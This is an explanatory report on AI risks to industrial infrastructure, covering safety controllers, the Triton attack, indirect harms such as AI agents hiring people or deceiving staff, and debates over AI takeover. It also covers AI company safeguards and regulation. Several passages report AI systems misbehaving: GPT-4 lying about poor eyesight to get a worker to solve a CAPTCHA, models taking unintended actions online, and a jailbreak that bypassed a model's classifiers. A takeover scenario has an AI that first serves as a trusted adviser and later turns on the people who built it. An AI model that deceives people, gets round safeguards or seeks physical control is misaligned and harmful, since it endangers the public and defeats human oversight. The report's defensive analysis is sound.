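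The ten failures matter more, because a filter can reject bad proposals but can't make the model produce a good one. If Gopali and colleagues' system rejects every proposal, it goes back to monitoring and takes no action, whereas Simplex would switch to a controller that engineers had already shown to be safe. Taking no action won't stop a tank that is already filling towards its damage level, so a water company using their system would still need its separate trip at 90%.

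Simulation could be more useful for catching dangerous combinations of values that limits on individual values miss. Hobbs and colleagues explain that working out every safe state in advance can become intractable for complicated systems. A computer can instead start from the present state and calculate whether the backup controller would still keep everything within bounds. This checks the actual combination of values, even if no engineer had listed it. But the calculation needs an accurate model and has to finish in time, and its predictions tend to get less accurate the further ahead they go.

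### The attack on a safety system

These designs all assume that attackers can't get into the safety equipment. In 2017, attackers got into it at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, which E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies as Petro Rabigh. The work there involved sulphur, and Fortune (2022) reported on the danger of running such a process without proper control.

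The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the Triton malware as designed to disable a plant's safety systems while everything appeared normal. If the attack had succeeded and the plant had then become unsafe, those systems might not have shut it down.

Instead, Triton caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. An investigation then uncovered the attack. The attackers used the malware in June and again in August, so the first shutdown evidently didn't get rid of them.

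The safety controllers' fail-safe design worked, since a fault in them stopped the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. But the refinery was also lucky that the malware had bugs. The attackers had moved from the office network through the control network to the safety system and added their own code to the controllers' memory. With that much access, they might have avoided the fault by testing their code better.

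AI could help attackers do that. The AI-assisted attackers in the August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA were also targeting Siemens' F-series safety controllers. A single one can run both a plant's safety program and its ordinary control program, which saves money but reduces the separation that protects the safety program. The agencies listed manipulation of interlocks and emergency shutdown systems only as a possible consequence.

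The FBI's advice after Triton is mostly to restore the separation. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, engineering workstations that never connect to any other network, and one-way gateways where other software needs safety data. It also recommends controlling the physical key switch on safety controllers, with an alarm whenever the key is in the "program" position. Where the switch actually blocks reprogramming, it protects against remote intruders because they can't turn the key. But a technician can leave the key in the "program" position, which is presumably why the FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys.

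### Designing out the worst outcomes

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for deciding where this kind of protection is worth building. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, traces it to a 2016 project with $300,000 in funding. After years of finding and fixing weaknesses in energy systems, the laboratory's researchers had concluded that they could not fix every weakness and that utilities needed a physical backstop.

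The method begins by assuming that the defences have already failed. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to suppose that the attacker has every password, full network and physical access, detailed knowledge of the plant and plenty of resources. The assumption is useful while AI is improving so quickly, because the team doesn't have to predict which skills an attacker could get from a model next year.

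The team then works through four phases:

1. It lists the events that would be catastrophic and ranks them by criteria such as how many people they affect, how long they last and what they cost.
2. It maps the equipment, software and suppliers on which each of the worst events depends.
3. It works out how an attacker would cause the event and what information they would need.
4. It changes the equipment or the process so that a digital attack can't cause the physical harm. If that is impossible, it uses the results of the third phase to detect and hinder an attacker.

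At the water company, the first phase might identify an overflow, an empty tank and a chlorine overdose as the worst events. In the fourth phase, the company could fit a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. It could also fit a narrower inlet pipe that halves the fastest filling rate to 0.25 percentage points a second. The level would then take at least 140 seconds to rise from 60% to 95%, and the company could raise the trip from 90% to 92%. An intruder who knew every password couldn't change the size of the pump or the pipe.

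These changes are cheapest when the company is buying a pump or pipe anyway. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* covers retrofits as well as new systems, which matters because most plants are already built.

The ranking also keeps the work manageable. Oberhaus reports that the laboratory and a large natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline studied how an attacker could cut the flow enough to affect power stations. They narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices, where the company could then concentrate its spending.

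The laboratory has carried out more than 35 engagements, and its first partner, Florida Power and Light, changed how it operated its digital systems. This suggests utilities find the method useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks the method has stopped, and Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory's own website. Idaho National Laboratory reserves its most intensive engagements for organisations highly critical to national security, according to its *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021). A small water company would probably have to use the training or hire one of the commercial firms that license the method. For a single tank, though, most of the benefit may come from asking one engineer what the worst possible set of commands could do.

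### When stopping is the harm

A forced shutdown prevents damage, but it is also an outage. Both of Triton's shutdowns interrupted production at the refinery, even though the attackers seem to have wanted something worse. An attacker who only wants an outage may be able to use the safety system to cause one. If the tank's level sensor falsely reads 95%, the trip holds the inlet shut, and the town uses up the water. A second trip at a low level could shut the outlet to protect the pumps, but then the town would lose its water sooner.

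Requiring two of three sensors to agree makes this attack harder. An alarm that calls someone to the site whenever the trip acts would also help, because a tank that serves a town takes much longer to empty than a valve takes to shut. But the company shouldn't let staff get used to overriding the trip remotely, since an intruder could then do the same.

Some systems have no safe way to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't halt in mid-air, so its backup controller has to keep it flying, perhaps in a circle. A hospital needs power throughout an attack. In such cases, the backup has to provide a reduced but acceptable service, which is much harder to design than a switch that turns everything off.

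Power grids have a further problem, because many actions that are safe locally can be dangerous together. Freeman and colleagues give the example of malware that spreads between smart electricity meters and uses their built-in ability to disconnect customers. Disconnecting one home is an ordinary operation that a local safety rule would not forbid. But if two million homes, each using 1 kilowatt, lost power in the same second, the grid would suddenly have 2,000 megawatts more generation than demand.

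Protective equipment can also spread a failure. A relay protects an overloaded line by disconnecting it, but the current then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. A sequence like this, with no attacker involved, helped cause the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected about 50 million people. Freeman and colleagues warn that someone who understands these automatic responses could trigger them with false data.

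A local rule can reduce the danger if engineers design it with the whole grid in mind. Suppose each meter waited a random time of up to 30 minutes before obeying a command to disconnect. Demand from the two million homes would then fall by about 67 megawatts a minute, and grid operators would have time to reduce generation and find out what was happening. The delay would have to be in hardware that the meter's software can't change, because otherwise malware could remove it.

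Random delays don't help with protective relays, which have to act within a fraction of a second. Instead, grid engineers have to study which lines can fail together and keep enough spare capacity on the other lines to carry the load. They can do this only for equipment they know about, and a utility usually can't tell what its neighbours' software or its customers' equipment will do at the same moment.

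## Can AI cause physical harm without access to a control system?

Even if the water company removes the hilltop tank's modem, keeps AI away from the set point and fits a separate trip that shuts the inlet at 90%, an AI agent could try to cause harm in other ways. It could phone the operator, pretend to be the pump supplier and ask for a change. It could pay someone to visit the tank. It could also leave the tank alone and disrupt the town's electricity or the company's office computers. These possibilities cast doubt on the last premise in the case for relying on disconnection, that an AI system without a channel to the equipment can't cause comparable harm.

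### Paying people for physical tasks

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, an online marketplace that listed more than 787,000 profiles by December. An agent or its owner posts a task, a place and the proof required, such as a photograph, and the site holds the payment until either of them approves the proof. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

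*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving, moving objects and meeting other people. The workers don't have to share its aims, since they see only their own task.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings public on February 20. Of these, 99 came through channels intended for software. A person can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the listings, but one account posted 20 of them with a median gap of 28 seconds. The median pay on the site was $25 per worker. The researchers found six kinds of abuse, including mass creation of fake accounts and impersonation in job interviews.

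None of the six was sabotage. The closest was a group of 12 listings for gathering or checking information. Seven of these were for phoning a public library and sending the answers to an address where software would collect them. A similar listing could be used to find out when a pumping station is staffed, and the worker might see nothing wrong with it.

So far, agents and their owners seem to be poor employers. Only 0.8% of the advertised places had been filled, although the median listing had 29 applications. A reporter who tried RentAHuman for two days earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). These findings come from the site's first weeks, and the site may work better now. Its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

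A stranger hired by an AI also starts outside the site's fence, and may refuse, get caught or call the police. The listing and payment leave records. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but they tested the rules on the same listings they had studied. Screening would work less well if the work were split into harmless-looking tasks for different people.

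### Deceiving people who already have access

An employee already has a key, a login and a reason to be at the site, so deceiving one may be more useful than hiring a stranger. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated imitations of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million.

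Neither case involved industrial equipment, but persuading someone to change a set point may be easier than persuading them to send $25 million. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on discussions among experts who thought attackers' use of AI had been incremental until then. They expected AI to strengthen technical defences but also to amplify impersonation and other attacks on human trust. If their forecast is right, companies that close their network connections should expect more attempts to deceive their staff.

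The tank's separate trip would still prevent an overflow if a caller persuaded the operator to raise the set point, but not if the caller persuaded a technician to disable the trip. The company could require staff to call the supplier back on a known number and have a second person approve any change to safety equipment. These precautions are old and cheap, but people tend to skip them when a request sounds urgent.

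### Changing the demand for electricity

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. An attacker who can't reach a power station may still be able to upset that balance by switching many customers' appliances on or off together. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier worries about AI and robots that act physically, partly because they are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every device of the same kind.

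In the 2018 paper "BlackIoT", Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University simulated attacks on power grids using internet-connected air conditioners and heaters. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% increase in demand led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load. They estimated that this would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or about one for every 67 Polish households. The simulation assumed that the attacker already controlled these appliances and could switch them on together when the grid was heavily loaded.

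The result also depends on how the model represents the grid's protection. In 2019, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick modelled it in detail for a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. They found that such attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but that its protection could prevent a total blackout in a wide variety of cases. Their study seems the better guide to a well-run grid, because operators design grids to survive sudden losses, but it is less reassuring for one already short of spare capacity.

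In August 2019, after a lightning strike and the unexpected loss of several generators in Britain, automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid. Losing generators has much the same effect on a grid as a sudden jump in demand. All the customers had power again within about 45 minutes, but some trains took much longer to restart because they needed a technician.

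False messages could change electricity demand without any hacking. Raman and colleagues (2020) studied fake discount notices that encouraged people in Greater London to use more electricity at peak times. They asked people in a survey whether they would follow such a notice and forward it to friends, then modelled how it would spread. The simulations produced blackouts across the city if the grid was already heavily loaded. But agreeing in a survey takes less effort than following the notice, so the true response could be much weaker.

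People also don't all respond at once. If 10 million households received a false offer and 5% each switched on a 2-kilowatt appliance, demand would rise by 1,000 megawatts. Spread over half an hour, the increase would be about 33 megawatts a minute, which would give operators time to respond. British demand jumped by around 2,800 megawatts after England's World Cup semi-final in 1990, and the grid coped, although operators knew in advance when the match was on.

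Machines that respond to prices are more worrying because they can act together. About 143,000 electric cars charging at 7 kilowatts each would also add 1,000 megawatts, and if their timers all started at the beginning of a period falsely reported as cheap, the increase could come within seconds. The water company's AI might add to it by running the pumps, since the company bought it to use cheap electricity. None of this would require an intruder to get into the company's or the car owners' systems.

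These studies don't test AI. An AI agent could help an attacker find flaws in appliances or write convincing messages, but it would still need access to many devices or a way to reach many customers. It would also have to strike when the grid had little spare capacity.

### Stopping a pipeline from the office

In May 2021, criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the eastern United States. They used ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down the pipeline, although there is no evidence that the criminals reached the equipment that controls it.

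According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, Colonial's operations supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the malware from spreading to the control network, "if it had not already". Staff shut the whole line in about 15 minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reported that the shutdown stopped roughly 5,500 miles of pipeline, affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, raised petrol prices and caused shortages at filling stations. The company began restarting the line five days later.

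Fortune (2021) reported that Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators he had feared far worse consequences because so much was uncertain. The attack therefore partly supports the case for separating networks. If Colonial had known that nothing could pass from the office network to the control network, perhaps because the only link was a one-way gateway, the supervisor would have had less reason to stop the fuel.

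Separation wouldn't have entirely removed the pipeline's dependence on billing. *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 essay in Understanding AI, describes the attack as hitting Colonial's billing infrastructure. A pipeline carries fuel for many customers, and a company that can't record who is owed what may not want to keep pumping for long, even if every valve works.

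Manual operation gave Colonial only limited help. Staff ran some segments by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring. Colonial had about 950 employees (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*), including office staff, or roughly one for every six miles of pipeline. Executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computerised controls would be faster. They paid about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half.

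The criminals were after money and needed no knowledge of pipelines. An AI agent that can break into office networks, as the strongest models did in AISI's tests, might be able to cause a similar shutdown without reaching the plant's control systems. Whether it could would depend on how much the victim relied on its office computers and how confident its staff were that the plant was safe.

### How the routes compare with direct control

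The entries below are rough judgements. They assume that the attack works, which is far from certain for any of them.

| Route | Speed once it starts | Likely reach | Chance of notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of equipment | Seconds to minutes | One plant, or several with the same setup | Low if the attacker falsifies readings | Hours, or months if equipment breaks |
| Hired stranger | Hours to days | One site at a time | High, with records of the job and payment | Depends on what the person does |
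| Deceived employee | Minutes | Usually one site | Fair, if staff check requests | As for direct control |
| Hacked appliances | Seconds | A region, if the grid is strained | Operators see the effect at once, but perhaps not the cause | Minutes if protection works, days after a wide blackout |
| False price messages | Minutes to hours | A city at worst | High, because the messages are public | Usually hours |
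| Attack on office computers | Hours to days before shortages | As large as the company's customer base | High once systems lock | Days to weeks |

Direct control is still the best way to break a particular machine. The attacker can repeat an action, watch the result and adjust, as the agents in PLCBench did. The attacker can sometimes also hide what is happening. Most indirect attacks are slower or much more visible, and they tend to interrupt a service without destroying the equipment that provides it.

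A deceived employee is the main exception, since the attacker uses that person's control of the equipment. Attacks that manipulate demand or target office computers can also affect far more people than an attack on one plant. A town might barely notice an overflowing tank and recover in a few days, while the Colonial shutdown disrupted fuel supplies across several states without damaging any pumps. Closing the channels to equipment therefore prevents some of the worst harm at individual sites, but some of the widest disruption remains possible.

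### Does AI need physical means of its own?

*A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the dispute over how AI could do catastrophic harm became more heated in 2026 after several technology executives endorsed slowing AI development. Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence alone gives an AI system power over the physical world.

Understanding AI is sceptical, arguing that a hostile AI would begin without workers, factories or natural resources, and that inventing a weapon wouldn't provide them. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in the 1930s how an atomic bomb might work, but building one took tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use it. The essay accepts that AI might trick some people into sending money or revealing secrets, but argues that it would be harder to get people to keep a secret and help for months or years, which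 a takeover would require. The AI would also need people to repair its data centres and power lines.

The essay proposes keeping people firmly in control of physical assets, with air gaps for critical systems. It lists Stuxnet, the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and Colonial as the most important attacks of the previous 15 years, and argues that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

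That is probably right about extinction but far too optimistic about other harms. If attacks became 100 times as frequent, three in 15 years would become 20 a year. If one of them resembled the Colonial attack and lasted ten times as long, the East Coast would lose the pipeline for about 50 days, which most governments would consider serious.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* replies to the sceptics with a scenario in which the AI doesn't need to recruit conspirators. The AI starts by advising the company that built it. It supplies a stream of profitable advances, so the company follows its advice, and companies that shut down their own advisers fall behind. People then build robots and automate the economy because doing so is profitable. By the time the AI turns against them, they have given it the physical means to harm them.

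A commenter on Understanding AI argued that warehouse workers already pack what a computer tells them to and drivers follow routes from a map service, so an AI that took over those systems could direct many people who had never agreed to help it. Timothy Lee, who wrote the essay, found these examples interesting but couldn't see how traffic jams and small drones would lead to taking over the world. He argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars would need building permits and a large workforce for its weapons factories, and that somebody would notice.

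Lee's reply works well against a secret army but less well against the adviser, whose factories would have permits, customers and proud owners. But *Stuxnet, not Skynet* also concedes a lot by calling automating the economy the hard part. Lee agreed elsewhere in the comments that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people will hand over that control, and competition among companies and among armies makes it hard to be confident that they won't.

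Being able to unplug a dangerous system is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because losing the system can itself cause harm. Colonial's staff shut down their pipeline, and the shutdown caused a fuel shortage. Disconnecting a system is easy to justify when the harm it could do is plainly worse than losing its service, but people often have to decide before they know whether it is.

### What RAND thinks extinction would require

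RAND's 2025 study examined whether AI could cause human extinction, a much higher bar than disruption. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and also wrote RAND's paper on shutting down the internet, describes the team's approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

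They concluded that launching all the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 of them, would most likely leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could plausibly come close to killing everyone, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Several hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the Earth uninhabitable.

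The team found four things that an AI would need:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these requirements were missing. This supports the sceptics' view that physical control matters. But the second and third requirements overlap, because an AI can control a chemical plant by persuading its owners to run it. An air gap around the plant's controllers would not stop an order from head office. Making several hundred megatons of gas would take a whole industry, though, so a great many people would have to miss or ignore what the gas was for.

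The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found extinction by AI alone unlikely at present, but warned of considerable devastation if people gave AI enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The four requirements for extinction offer little reassurance to a government trying to prevent long blackouts or fuel shortages, because the Colonial attack led to fuel shortages even though the attackers had only an ordinary criminal motive and no control over the pipeline.

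Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of society could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and that it would not need to hurry. This fairly answers RAND's doubts about whether such an AI could reach every survivor, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control of society, which is the step Lee doubts.

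The fourth requirement may give the strongest protection for now, since power lines and data centres still need people to repair them. That protection could weaken as robots improve. RAND has warned elsewhere that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In 2023, Lee expected that robots would not do a large share of physical work for a few decades, but general-purpose models have recently become better at controlling robots, which may shorten that time.

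## Who can enforce these limits?

Removing the tank's modem or fitting a separate automatic shutoff helps only if someone pays for the change, makes it and keeps it in place. An AI company can refuse to help an attacker plan an overflow, the water company can refuse to give a supplier a permanent login, and a government can punish either company for carelessness. By December 2026, the leading AI companies were refusing many requests about industrial equipment, but almost no law in force governed what an operator may let an AI system do to a valve.

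### What AI companies refuse to do

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has strict safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of them in Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. "Dual use" means that the help is useful to both attackers and defenders.

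| Category | Example close to a water plant's work | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulating a water or power process by digital means | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing the security of PLCs or safety systems | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning for systems that anyone can reach online | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
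| Benign | Configuring a firewall, installing updates, planning for disasters | Allow, apart from false alarms |

This policy also affects the water company, which might want to test whether its own PLC accepts commands from strangers. Fable 5 should refuse to run that test, because the classifier can't distinguish the PLC's owner from an intruder.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. SecurityWeek reported early figures showing that at least 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. But most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security, so the figure is little indication of how often the classifiers block a plant engineer's legitimate requests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting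 that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and didn't find one.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

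The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. That makes the bypass less serious, but an attacker blocked by Fable 5 can therefore get some of the same help from those models.

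OpenAI gives some security researchers fewer restrictions once it knows who they are, under a scheme it announced in February 2026 (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). Individual applicants must pass an identity check that includes a government ID. Since September 1, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password, or go back to ordinary access (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). These checks should stop most impostors, but they do less to stop a verified user from misusing the access.

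AI companies have more control over models inside their own laboratories. In autumn 2026, after models took unintended actions online, OpenAI cut live internet access for its frontier training, and Anthropic did the same for its internal evaluations.

### How attackers get around the companies

An AI company can close an account, but it can't recall an open-weight model that an attacker has already downloaded. The attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. As open-weight models improve, the safeguards on the best commercial models restrict a smaller share of what attackers can do.

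Resold access weakens identity checks. Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 that some attackers were using AI models through illicitly resold access. The AI company then knows only the seller, who may have passed every check, and sees many buyers' requests mixed together in one account. Closing the account would stop all those buyers, at least until the seller opened another.

Requests that look like ordinary engineering are the hardest to screen. An intruder who wants to overfill the tank needs the same code as the water company's engineer to write a new set point to a PLC. The intruders in the August 2026 Siemens advisory disguised their scripts as monitoring tools, and they could presumably describe them that way to an AI model too.

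Suppose one in 10,000 requests for PLC code comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of attackers while wrongly blocking 1% of engineers. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 attackers and about 10,000 engineers, or roughly 100 engineers for every attacker. The numbers are invented, but any screen for rare misuse has this problem. Blocked engineers may also move to a competitor with looser rules, and attackers can reword their requests and try again.

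Reviewing all of an account's requests would help detect misuse. One request for PLC code is weak evidence, but the same account might also have asked how to find exposed controllers in a foreign country. Anthropic monitors for patterns of misuse after the fact, which may be too late to stop an attack that takes minutes once the code is ready.

### Who pays for a small utility's defences?

The water company can refuse a connection without waiting for an AI company or a new law. But somebody there has to know the connection exists, understand why it is dangerous and have time to deal with it. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that many water utilities lack the money and the in-house security staff that larger operators have.

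Larger companies may have the staff but not agree on who is in charge. At the workshop that Crichton and colleagues organised, one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. If no executive is responsible for the risk, nobody has a clear duty to refuse when a supplier asks for remote access to a new AI product.

Equipment makers can spare their customers some of this work. They can sell PLCs that won't run until the owner sets a password and that block remote changes until the owner allows them, which protects even a utility with no security staff. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require makers to sell connected products with secure default settings, with most of its requirements applying from December 2027. Neither these settings nor the Act helps with PLCs that utilities have already installed.

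In 2026, the US government and several AI companies began offering help:

- An executive order of June 2 set up a central channel through which operators, the federal government and leading AI companies can get flaws fixed before attackers exploit them. It also told federal agencies to help organisations such as local utilities and rural hospitals get AI security tools, according to S&P Global.
- The Department of Energy is paying for a programme in which the American Public Power Association helps local electricity utilities assess both their office and their industrial systems.
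- The White House started a pilot for water systems in Texas and has been developing similar efforts for other sectors.
- OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives water systems, electricity providers and local governments access to its models. It includes a pilot to train state and local cyber defenders (Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026)).
- Anthropic committed up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reports that smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000 each, with extra places for large bodies such as water and power districts.

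Anthropic's credits would cover 150 grants of $100,000, or $300 for each of the about 50,000 community water systems in the United States if split equally. The credits pay for the use of AI models. Claude could review firewall rules for a utility that can't afford a consultant, but somebody still has to visit the site to find and unplug an unrecorded modem. The Department of Energy's programme seems closer to what a small utility needs, because it starts by assessing the utility's own equipment and policies.

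The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that includes sellers of industrial security products, published 18 recommendations on November 17. According to The IT Nerd's summary, the coalition wants stronger requirements for makers to build security into their products, protection for old equipment that nobody can update, and more money for operators that can't afford security. It also wants AI developers, agencies and operators to work together more closely. Its members would profit from much of this spending, though the advice may still be sound.

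John Strand, the security company owner who doubted that some old systems could be isolated, called the advice great but said the industry had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He complained that such reports tell organisations to replace or separate their old systems without giving them a realistic way to do it. His complaint is fair, and more advice probably won't change much unless money and skilled people come with it.

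### What the law requires now

The guidance on AI in OT from CISA and eight other agencies is voluntary, so operators can ignore it without breaking the law. The table compares the main binding rules and one prominent bill that failed. "Risk plan" here means any duty to assess risks and decide what to do about them.

| Rule | Forbids AI control? | Requires human control or an override? | Requires a risk plan? |
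|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for some safety systems from December 2027 | Yes, for the same systems |
| EU network-security law | No | No | Yes |
| UK network-security law | No | No | Yes |
| US grid standards | No | Certified people must staff the main control rooms | Yes, with specific rules on access |
| US nuclear rules | Largely, for a power reactor's controls | Yes | Yes |
| US federal water law | No | No | Yes, for systems serving over 3,300 people |
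| Montana's Right to Compute Act | No | No | Yes |
| California's SB 833 (not passed) | No | Approval before action, with a wide exception | Yearly assessment |

The nuclear rules come closest to a ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long allowed only licensed operators to handle a power reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls while the reactor runs. Conventional safety systems can shut the reactor down automatically. The commission has been rewriting many of its regulations since a 2025 executive order, so these requirements may change, especially for new kinds of reactor.

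The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and American regulators can fine a company over $1 million a day for each violation. Companies must put their more important control systems behind a defined electronic boundary. Anyone who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. An AI supplier's staff would have to follow the same rules, but the standards don't specify whether the supplier's model may open a breaker. They also mostly don't cover the local networks that deliver power to homes.

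The EU's network-security directive (NIS2) requires medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, water and transport to manage their cyber risks and to give an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's 2018 regulations similarly require "appropriate and proportionate" security, with fines of up to £17 million, but they exclude water suppliers that serve fewer than 200,000 people. The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 to cover more companies, including data centres and large IT suppliers. The directive and the 2018 regulations both treat AI as one risk among many, so a company could let an AI model control its valves and still comply.

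American water systems have weaker obligations. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine water system inspections, but several states sued and the agency withdrew the instruction.

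### Which AI counts as a safety component?

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI in infrastructure. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies may still use high-risk systems that meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that a person can override its output and stop it safely, and that person must be made aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so an arrangement like the one at ENEOS, where operators can stop the AI at any time, could probably comply.

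These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A few days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The amendment also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main requirements and required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

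Systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells one AI pump controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, which is an odd incentive for a safety law. The exemption may be less useful for AI that needs frequent updates, since a big enough update would end it.

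The Act's definition of a safety component matters even more than its dates. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure endangers them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk. Systems that forecast electricity demand or grid imbalances are not classed as high-risk. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in imbalance forecasting could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm too indirect.

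If the water company were in Europe, an AI system that chose the tank's set point to save electricity would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI that only optimises performance or cost. A regulator could argue that the rules do apply, since a bad set point might overfill the tank and the definition mentions failures that endanger property. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also limits the rules to operators that a government has designated "critical entities". The same product could therefore be high-risk when a large city's water company uses it but not when a small town's does.

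The Act would thus regulate AI that protects equipment more strictly than AI that runs it. This makes some sense, because a plant with a dependable safety system can tolerate mistakes by its main controller. But this reasoning holds only if the plant has such a system, and the high-risk rules don't require an operator to install one before letting AI choose the set point.

### Two American states

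Montana and California both considered bills to give people the power to overrule AI in infrastructure, and both became weaker as they went through the legislatures.

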